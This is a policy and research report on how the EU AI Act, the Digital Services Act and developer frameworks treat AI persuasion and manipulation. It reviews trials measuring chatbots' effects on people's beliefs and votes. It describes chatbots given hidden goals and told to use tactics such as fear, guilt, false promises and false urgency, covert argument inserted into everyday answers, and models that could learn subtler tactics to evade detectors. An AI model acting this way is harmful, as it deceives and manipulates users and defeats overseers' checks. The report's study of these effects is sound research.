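The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes a general-purpose AI model from an AI system. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts a system into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

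The legal term "deployer" is therefore narrower than "deploying organisation". In the example of the newspaper with a chatbot for questions about local politics, the company that trained the language model is the provider of the model. The newspaper had the chatbot built around that model and offers it under its own name, so the newspaper is probably both the provider and the deployer of the AI system. A reader who uses the chatbot at home to ask about the housing tax is neither a provider nor a deployer. Within a large company, the provider can be one subsidiary. For example, OpenAI names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its most capable models in the EU.

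Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned some forms of manipulation outright. It prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if the techniques meet two conditions. They must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation in a similar way.

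The harm here lies mainly at the human interaction layer, and the ban includes the same comparison as the definition of influence. A transcript full of manipulative tactics would show only that the technique was used. The Act doesn't prescribe a test for the ban's other elements. The words "reasonably likely" allow an authority to act before anyone suffers harm, and a trial with volunteers could help show that harm was likely.

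A changed belief alone is not enough for the ban to apply. The biased writing assistant in the Cornell experiments shifted opinions, but the researchers did not show that it led anyone to a harmful decision. Small shifts among millions of voters might fall outside the ban for the same reason, even if together they decided a referendum.

For the most capable models, the Act also places duties on the model's provider, regardless of who builds the final product. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must always assess. The Code describes such manipulation as strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. An influence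 campaign that relied on honest arguments could fit this description, whereas Article 5 applies only to subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques.

The Code accepts evidence about a model's capabilities, propensities and effects. Methods range from question sets and red teaming to simulations and studies with people, and signatories also monitor models after release. For each of the four listed risks, signatories must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. OpenAI's public framework omits these tiers for manipulation. The fuller document it summarizes may include them, but OpenAI's preference for monitoring fits poorly with the Code's requirement to assess a model before it reaches the market.

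A provider following the Code has to anticipate distortion across a population, but other organisations often build the products that reach those people. The provider may know a lot about the model but very little about a campaign's system prompt or who will read the answers.

### "Systemic risk" and the systemic impact layer

The AI Act calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to these models' high-impact capabilities, so the label does not mean that anyone has found an effect on society. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

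The EU AI Act applies the label "systemic risk" to models, although the feared harm often belongs to the systemic impact layer. A model qualifies for the label if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. A model can therefore get the label before any member of the public has used it. If a small model ran the writing tools of hundreds of newspapers and their opinion pages grew more alike, the impact would be systemic, but the model would not get the label unless the Commission designated it on other grounds.

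OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" both for systemic risks under the AI Act and for catastrophic risks under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Its definition includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This part of the definition doesn't cover a slow change in public opinion, which isn't a single incident. When a company reports that it has assessed "systemic risk", readers should check which legal definition it used and whether anyone measured an effect on a society.

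### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce the systemic risks that stem from their design, functioning or use. In the DSA, "systemic risk" is closer to the systemic impact layer, because the listed risks include harm to elections, public security and media pluralism. The list also includes harm to users' mental well-being, which is an effect on individuals.

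On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated under the EU's strictest digital safety rules, according to Hajdari's (2026) *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine because it can search the web when responding to users. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*. The additional duties begin in January 2027.

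It is unsettled whether ChatGPT's duties as a designated search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) cover ordinary conversation. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversation. She adds that classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have protected OpenAI from liability. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision doesn't appear to separate the two functions. They think the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. The Commission can investigate related systems "where applicable", which leaves room for either reading. The answer matters a great deal for influence, because a chatbot can, for example, argue for a tax at length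 without searching the web.

The DSA gives regulators and researchers evidence that a developer lacks before release. OpenAI will have to submit to independent audits, and vetted researchers will be able to request data to study systemic risks. Other researchers will have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of AlgorithmWatch, which is using this kind of access to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites and so reduce media pluralism. OpenAI recently announced ads in ChatGPT across Europe, so it will also have to include its advertising system in the assessment. Fines can reach 6% of global annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*.

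However, records of use have no control group. To show influence, researchers would still need a comparison, such as one between users who received a feature earlier and users who received it later.

The gaps differ from rule to rule:

| Rule | Object regulated | Layer of the harm named | Evidence accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold | Model | Mostly systemic impact | Model tests, trials with people, expert judgement and later monitoring | No set method for getting from a trial to severe harm |
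| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Models and agentic systems | None for persuasion since April 2025 | No persuasion test required | Persuasion depends on usage rules and investigations |
| Code of Practice, harmful manipulation | Model "with systemic risk" | Mostly systemic impact | Tests of capabilities, propensities and effects, and later monitoring | Other organisations may control the products and their use |
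| AI Act, Article 5 | AI system and its use | Mainly human interaction | No prescribed test, but harm must be real or reasonably likely | Changed beliefs that lead to no harmful decision |
| Digital Services Act | Very large online service | Human interaction and systemic impact | Risk assessments, audits and data for researchers | Records of use don't show what would have happened otherwise |

### Arguments over thresholds for models

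One argument for model-level thresholds is timing. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone can keep a copy, so the developer cannot recall the model. A test before release is then the last chance to prevent every later misuse. Even a rough test can justify caution. At Google DeepMind, an alert leads first to closer assessment, and a developer can set the alert threshold low to allow for error. A reassuring result deserves less trust. The test may have measured the wrong thing, and a short trial with volunteers may reveal little about months of use by lonely or angry people. OpenAI treats any one-time test of capability as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

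A model is also a convenient point of control. Thousands of products may run on it, so a developer who trains away a deceptive behavior improves all of them at once, and a regulator can supervise a few developers more easily than every newspaper and campaign. But this control is incomplete, because a customer's system prompt can bring back some of the behavior that training discouraged, and a customer refused by one developer may go to another. When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model, it considers the added risk likely to be low if other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. This reasoning is sensible for one company, but if every developer follows it, each can release a manipulative model because the others already have.

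The main argument against model-level thresholds is that harm depends on use. The same ability can help a health service persuade people to stop smoking and help a fraudster steal people's savings. A strict limit on the model would hinder both, while a weak model could still do damage if someone used it on frightened pensioners. Defenders of thresholds can answer that a model that crosses one can still be released with safeguards against misuse, such as user verification and monitoring. This works for a hosted product, but much less well for published weights, because the developer can't watch what people do with their copies.

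OpenAI's preference for monitoring has the same limit. Monitoring can catch an influence campaign that no test anticipated, but only on services the company can observe, and often after the campaign has reached people. The case for a threshold on the model is therefore strongest when release is irreversible, and weaker for a chatbot whose operator can see how people use it and quickly change its instructions.

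## Does a test of the model predict its effect on people?

The studies that have compared models' capability scores with their effects on people have so far found a weak or uneven match. A score that reliably predicted those effects would be useful because a developer can run an automated test on a new model overnight and repeat it for every later version, while a trial with thousands of volunteers is slow and expensive.

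Some benchmarks of manipulative behaviour give a model a persuasion task and record whether it refuses or uses unethical tactics. Others are collections of conversations from films, courtrooms or reality television in which people have labelled the manipulative parts. Researchers use these collections to develop detectors, often language models with written instructions, that can score a chatbot's transcripts. A benchmark can show that a model used guilt to try to sell a savings account, but not whether the guilt would have led a customer to buy it, because no customer took part.

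### One model persuading another

Another method puts a second model in the customer's place. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes a voting test in which an "influencer" model discussed a ballot measure, such as one on school funding, with a "voter". The voter was always OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers picked the influencer's side at random and counted a success if the voter ended up on that side. The 23 model versions in the results table had success rates from 56.8% to 97.2%.

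A rate of 56.8%, or "more than half the time", is a small effect. The influencer's side was chosen at random, so a voter that ignored the conversation would still have ended up on that side about half the time, and the lab's own safety score uses 50% as the baseline. The 97.2% achieved by Alibaba's QwQ-32b is a large effect, but it only shows that QwQ-32b can persuade o4-mini.

The lab also ran the same test on people and on a model, so the results can be compared directly. It recruited 8,913 participants, who each discussed three of nine topics, such as nuclear power or a ban on disposable plastics, with a model that was secretly trying to reverse their view. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after. Any movement towards the other side counted as a success, even from 2 to 3. The lab then repeated the test with o4-mini as the participant, drawing its starting opinions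 from the same distribution as the people's.

| Persuading model | Success with people | Success with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4% | 85.6% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.2% | 61.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 47.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.1% | 49.1% |

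The average success rate was 51% with people and 76% with the simulated voter. Shanghai AI Lab concluded that models can't directly stand in for people, but it saw a similar trend in both sets of results and thought researchers might be able to correct for the difference. A simple correction doesn't work. Subtracting the average gap of 25 points would give GPT-4o a rate of about 65%, when its real rate with people was 43.5%, and o4-mini about 30%, when its real rate was 54.3%. The order changes as well. GPT-4o came second with the simulated voter and second to last with people, and the correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement. (o4-mini may have done badly in simulation because it was arguing with a copy of itself.)

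These differences would affect decisions about safeguards. The lab proposed a success rate of 60% as a "yellow line", an early warning for extra safeguards. Seven of the nine models crossed it with the simulated voter, but only Claude Sonnet 4 crossed it with people.

The human figures also have a weakness, because the lab describes no control group that talked about something else. Someone who starts at 1 can only stay there or move up, so some of these successes would probably have happened without persuasion.

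*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an update from the same lab, tested ten newer models on simulated voters only. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 98.8% of the conversations about attitudes and 92.7% of the votes. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the lowest rate of the ten on attitudes (82.2%) and the highest on votes (94.4%), so a model's rank can depend heavily on the task. Results also depend on which model plays the voter. When the researchers retrained a small Qwen model to resist persuasion, the average shift achieved by the same eight persuading models fell from 3.56 points to 1.34.

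Simulated voters also respond to different things than people do. Chen and colleagues found that models give less weight to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility than did the forum users whose decisions they were predicting. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. Appeals to authority were associated with smaller shifts in opinion, both in their sample of 32 and in 750 debates from an earlier study. A developer who used simulated voters to search for dangerous tactics might therefore pick the wrong ones. Moore and colleagues also found that even a naive persuader could sway an ordinary simulated user, and that switching to another simulator changed which persuading models ranked highest.

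### The Google DeepMind trials

The largest body of evidence on this question comes from nine Google DeepMind studies by Akbulut and colleagues, which covered public policy, finance and health and involved 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. The company bases its harmful manipulation tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro on these evaluations (Google DeepMind, 2026).

The researchers assigned about a third of the participants to each group: the chatbot told to manipulate, the chatbot with only a hidden goal, and the static cards, which held short arguments or reviews. The manipulative tactics came from a list of eight:

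- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning an out-group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- false urgency
- pressure to conform

In the policy studies, participants gave their view on a national issue, such as high-speed rail in the UK or the status of gig workers in India. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer known side effects.

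Every participant gave a rating from 0 to 100 before and after. If the chatbot or cards argued against a participant's first view, the researchers checked whether the rating crossed 50, which they called a flip. If the participant already leaned the way the chatbot or cards argued, or had no preference, they checked whether the rating moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. For example, a participant at 40 who heard arguments against a policy had to reach 20 or lower to count as "strengthened". These cut-offs are crude, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a move from 5 to 45 doesn't.

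Participants also completed two behavioural tasks. In one, they could make a commitment that cost no money, such as signing a petition or agreeing to see an adviser. In the other, they could donate their bonus, which was a few dollars at most, to a campaign group, invest it in their chosen strategy or give it up for a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants didn't know that until afterwards.

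This table shows the share of participants with each outcome.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: view strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: choice flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: choice strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
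| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: choice flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: choice strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome (the number of people with it divided by the number without) in two groups. Odds ratios can make a difference look larger than percentages do. In finance, the odds of a flip were 3.44 times as high with the manipulative chatbot as with the cards, but the share of people who flipped didn't quite double.

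The chatbot was most effective in finance, less so in policy and least in health. In health, the version with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer people's choices than the cards did. The health cards took the form of focus-group reviews and moved more people than the cards in the other two domains, which may partly explain the result. The chatbot itself may also have been worse on health. Participants found it more repetitive and less helpful there, perhaps because safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. A developer who had tested only finance would have badly overestimated the chatbot's effect on choices about supplements.

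Effects on behaviour were smaller than effects on beliefs. Of the six behavioural outcomes, only petitions and the investment of the bonus differed significantly between the chatbot groups and the card readers.

Results also differed by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most differences between the UK and the US were not significant. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to act. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that findings from one country may not hold in another. That caution is sensible, but these comparisons are weak evidence about the AI because they pool the chatbot groups with the card readers. If people in one country sign more petitions regardless of what they read, the pooled figures would differ even if the chatbot had the same effect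 everywhere. Differences in the policy results could also reflect the topics, which varied by country.

### More manipulation, similar effects

In the policy studies, the researchers also measured propensity by using a language model to mark chatbot responses that contained any of the eight tactics. It marked 30.3% of responses from the chatbot told to manipulate, and 8.8% from the chatbot with only a hidden goal. Despite this gap, the table shows almost no difference in flipped views, petitions or donations. Across all three domains, the two prompts led to significantly different results on only three of the twelve outcomes, none of them behavioural.

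One likely explanation is that most of the persuasion came from ordinary arguments. Over 90% of the responses from the chatbot with only a hidden goal contained none of the eight tactics, yet it changed the minds of 46% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 31% for the cards. A warning of national decline may add little once a chatbot has answered someone's objections about the cost of a railway.

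Some tactics may also put people off. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in beliefs and behaviour, while maligning an out-group and casting doubt on the user's surroundings correlated with more change in beliefs. If some tactics make people more likely to change and others make them less likely, a count of all eight can rise without any difference in how much people change. But these correlations don't establish causation. The chatbot may have appealed to fear mainly when a participant was already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped a little.

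Measurement error could also hide a real link between tactics and outcomes. The language model that marked the tactics agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57.3% of difficult ones. People also disagree with each other about difficult examples, because whether a message is a fair warning or an appeal to fear depends on how serious the danger is. Marking errors weaken any correlation within individual conversations. They matter less for the comparison between the two prompts, because the gap in manipulation was large and participants were assigned at random.

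Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar mismatch with a different model and everyday questions. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for advice on matters such as investing or loneliness. In some groups the chatbot had a hidden incentive, such as making the user more dependent on it. The researchers scored every conversation using the instructions from existing detectors of manipulation and deception, and compared the scores with how far each person's belief had moved. Nearly all the correlations were close to zero, between −0.05 and 0.04. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5, which had a correlation of 0.14.

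Asking a model to predict the change directly worked better. Four models read each conversation and the person's starting rating, then estimated the final rating. Their predicted shifts had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real ones, but the estimates were off by an average of 14 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. Even these modest results probably overstate how well a developer could predict the shift before release. The conversations included the person's replies, which may show that they are changing their mind, and a test without people has no such replies. The starting rating also helps, because someone near one end of the scale has little room to move further in that direction.

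These results suggest that a developer who screens models by their transcripts could overestimate how many minds a model with many manipulative responses changes, and underestimate the number for a model with a clean transcript. A filter that blocked every response with any of the eight tactics would have let through more than nine in ten responses from the chatbot with only a hidden goal.

Even a model's measured propensity to manipulate depends on whether the participants are real people. When Akbulut and colleagues used simulated participants instead, the share of manipulative responses rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under the manipulative prompt and from 8.8% to 22.3% under the other prompt. They attribute the increase to differences in how real and simulated participants behave.

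### Why measure attempts at all?

Even if manipulative tactics add so little, Akbulut and colleagues would count the attempt to manipulate someone as a harm in itself. They call this process harm, and distinguish it from outcome harm in what the person then believes or does. For example, a chatbot that tries to frighten a pensioner into a risky investment has wronged him even if he doesn't invest. A developer might reasonably ignore these tactics and measure only changes in belief, but would then miss process harm.

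This argument rests on a moral view that not everyone will share, but there are also practical reasons to measure propensity. Efficacy alone can't distinguish a manipulative chatbot from a good teacher. The finance results may partly reflect learning, since people who used the chatbot could ask about the funds and people who read the cards couldn't. A developer who tried to reduce the measured effect might only make the chatbot less informative. Developers can also train a model directly to stop making false promises, but they can't train it to have no effect on people. And simulated conversations allow harsher tests than would be ethical with volunteers.

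A model trained to lower its score on the eight tactics could learn subtler ones that the detector misses. Its measured propensity would then fall while its effect on people stayed the same. Propensity scores are therefore good evidence of what a model attempts under given instructions, but a low score is poor evidence that the model is harmless.

### Limits of the trials

Akbulut and colleagues paid their participants, who had to finish the task and couldn't leave the browser window to look anything up. At home, a bored or suspicious user can close the chat or check a claim elsewhere. The stakes were also low, and someone who will risk a one-dollar bonus on a fund may be much more careful with a pension. But the effect may be larger on people in distress or after months of use, so the trials could overestimate or underestimate it.

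The cards used for comparison with the chatbot were also one-sided. In policy, all six argued for the side the chatbot would have taken. In finance and health, three praised the favoured option and three criticised the alternative. No group got a balanced account, and none went without information. The results therefore show how much more the chatbot influenced people than one-sided cards did, which is probably less than its total effect. They don't show what people would have chosen with full information.

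The 15-point gap in flipped policy views between the cards and the chatbot with only a hidden goal is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't show how much of that influence was manipulation, because the efficacy measure also counts honest persuasion.

The main trials used one model, Gemini 3 Pro, and this is the most important gap for screening. The model's propensity to manipulate differed between two prompts, so the trials can't show whether models that manipulate more also change more minds. Shanghai AI Lab tested nine models on people but didn't count their manipulative tactics. A developer choosing between two models needs a study that compares models on both their manipulative tactics and their effect on people.

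### What would justify skipping the human trial

To replace a human trial of its next model with an automated test, a developer would first need results from a good number of models that had gone through both. The automated predictions would have to be fixed before anyone saw the human results. The human trials would need control groups, and some of the models should be newer than those used to design the test. A correlation across individual conversations, such as the one Shen and colleagues found, isn't enough, because a release decision depends on differences between models or configurations.

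The match would also have to hold for the intended use. The results of Akbulut and colleagues varied so much between finance and health that a test validated on investment advice would need new evidence before anyone relied on it for medical advice. It would also need new evidence for a new country or a very different group of users.

The accuracy a test needs depends on the decision it informs. If a developer adds safeguards when the success rate reaches 60%, a test with a typical error of 20 points is too inaccurate for a model near that threshold, though it might be accurate enough for one far below it.

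Simulated users should also be checked for whether they change their minds as people do. Moore and colleagues built a simulated user that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs and updates them after each argument, then compared how its beliefs changed during a conversation with how real people's did. About half of the people barely changed their views, while the rest shifted early and then partly drifted back. The new simulator scored 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and 65 for an ordinary simulated user. However, the judge was another language model, and the only persuader in the human data was GPT-5, so the study doesn't establish that the simulator would rank different persuading models as people would.

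Evidence that the test predicts a model's effect on people would also go out of date. If a developer trained new models to do well on the test, the models might learn to get good scores from the simulated user or the detector without becoming any less persuasive to people, so the developer would have to repeat the human trial from time to time.

Until someone has done this work, automated tests are most useful for deciding which models and prompts to try on people first. A low score is still a poor reason to skip a trial. For example, o4-mini came second to last against the simulated voter but changed more people's minds than five of the other eight models.

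## From an effect in an experiment to an effect on a population

A trial with volunteers measures how much a chatbot changes the attitudes of people who have agreed to talk to it, which most voters have not. Estimating the effect on the electorate also requires knowing how many voters would have such a conversation unpaid, how much of the change lasts, and what would have persuaded those voters if the chatbot hadn't. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes under "enforced exposure", so it doesn't show who would engage by choice.

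### Trials before three national elections

The trials that caused the most alarm appeared in "Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues" by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2025). Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The chatbot had instructions to stay respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to the person's stated preferences, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). A typical chat lasted about six minutes, according to Smithsonian magazine.

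Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump one moved a little over two points towards Trump. Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved more, by up to 10 points before their 2025 elections, according to AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* gives the samples as about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. The largest shift was among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where opinions were presumably less settled than those about Trump.

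These points are positions on a scale rather than shares of the vote, so a Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 is still a Trump supporter. The researchers therefore also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day, and about one in 25 in the US and one in 10 in Canada and Poland switched. David Rand, a senior author, warned AFP that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes". About a third of the American effect remained after a month. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a British study of what makes chatbots persuasive, similarly found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after the same interval.

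Vargiu and Nai contrast the results with political advertising, which they estimate changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is unfair because that estimate comes from field experiments, where voters could ignore the campaign, while participants in the trial could not ignore the chatbot. Vargiu and Nai also say the chatbots beat the average ad in survey experiments, which is a fairer comparison.

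The participants came from online gig-work platforms and, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Knowing this may have made them more resistant than ordinary users, but payment kept them in the conversation. Outside a trial, a rival campaign may also reach people the next day.

### AI against expert persuaders

A campaign considering a chatbot will want to know how persuasive it is compared with the campaign's own staff. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the four, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a person (they weren't told which), and then rated their agreement again.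 A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in scale points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for a second round after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Even after this training, they lost to the AI by 4.1 points.

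The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The quantity of claims mattered more than their accuracy, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

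In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Unlike most persuasion trials, the experiment measured real behaviour with real money, which matters because a shift in attitude may be a poor guide to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but these were not necessarily related to the effects on attitudes.

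The effects faded over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither group of participants gave detectably more than the control group.

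The paper gives reasons to be cautious about inferring an effect on a population from the experiment. The AI may be unable to reach its intended audience, since platforms increasingly verify their users. In mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message often varies far more than its persuasiveness. It is also hard to hold people's attention for 15 minutes without paying them. The participants had all chosen to take part in a survey, many of them several times. Hackenburg and colleagues thought people might learn to dismiss arguments from AI, but found the evidence weak because labelling a message as AI-written hasn't been shown to make it less persuasive.

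### Eight weeks of covert argument

The closest test so far of persuasion in ordinary use comes from Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. It is a field experiment, so people used a chatbot for their own purposes over two months instead of sitting down for one assigned debate. Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups:

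- The covert group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without announcing that it was doing so.
- The comparison group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The overt group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

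The gap has several plausible explanations. People mostly ask chatbots about work, recipes and homework, so many participants may have gone eight weeks without mentioning the policy. When it did come up, the chatbot could only slip an argument into an answer about something else, whereas an open conversation can consist entirely of arguments. Timing may also have contributed, since the effect of a covert argument from the second week had six weeks to fade before the experiment ended, while the open conversation came last.

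It matters a lot which of these explanations is right. Suppose only one participant in ten raised the policy, and each of them moved by 0.34 standard deviations. The average would be 0.034, and covert persuasion would be nearly as strong as open persuasion for anyone it reached. The average could then be much larger if the chatbot raised the subject itself, or if the subject were one people discuss every day. If instead everyone encountered the arguments and hardly anyone cared, the average would be the same, but there would be less to worry about.

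The estimate of the covert effect is also rough. With three groups of equal size, the margin of error on a difference between two of them would be between 0.05 and 0.09 standard deviations, depending on how well people's earlier opinions predict their later ones. The true covert effect could therefore be zero or as high as about 0.12, which is still only a third of the effect of one open conversation.

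Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a sound criticism of treating the experiments' results directly as forecasts.

 

But the experiment covered only one kind of policy, and people may hold economic opinions less firmly than opinions on abortion or immigration. Participants used a chatbot built for the study, which they may have trusted or used less than their usual one. They also took part as individuals, so their friends and colleagues weren't hearing the same arguments. No trial of this kind can show what happens when a whole society hears them at once.

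### The exposure arithmetic

A rough formula connects an effect in a trial to an effect on a population:

> population effect ≈ (share who engage × effect per person × share of the effect that lasts) − what would have persuaded them anyway

The first three terms are multiplied together, so if any one of them is very small, the product is small too. AI texting is an example. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns in the 2026 US midterms used chatbots to text voters. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who described himself as "personally pretty against AI". The campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions. A person usually writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Some of these chatbots try to change voters' minds, but many mainly record what voters care about.

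By July 2026, Vector Political, a firm that runs such conversations, had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). Thirty thousand conversations is 1.2% of the number of texts. We can generously assume that each conversation had the full 21-point effect of Kalla's open conversation.

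| Stage | Calculation | Average shift across everyone texted |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 1.2% × 21 points | 0.25 points |
| After a month, if a third lasts | 0.25 × 0.33 | 0.08 points |
| After five to ten months, if a seventh lasts | 0.25 × 0.14 | 0.03 points |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody measured what the texts did and the fading rates come from other trials on other topics. Among 2.5 million people, a change of 0.25 percentage points is about 6,300 changed opinions on the day and about 900 by the last row. That could matter in a very close race, but only if the opinions turned into votes.

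The number of texts also isn't the number of voters reached. If each voter received three, the texts reached about 830,000 people, the share who engaged was 3.6%, and the first figure in the table rises to about 0.76 points. But 21 points is probably too high for a text message. The chatbot in Kalla's experiment argued against each person's existing view, while many of the voters who reply to a campaign will already agree with it and have no room to move toward it. The format is also a handicap, because short messages removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters. KERA News reports that Convos, another texting firm, has its bots open with a sentence, an introduction and a question.

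The subtracted term is the hardest to estimate. A campaign gains a chatbot's full effect if no volunteer would have reached the voter, but if the chatbot replaces a canvasser who would have moved the voter by 6.9 points, the campaign gains only the difference between the two effects. Rival campaigns can also text the same voters, and some of the shifts will then cancel out.

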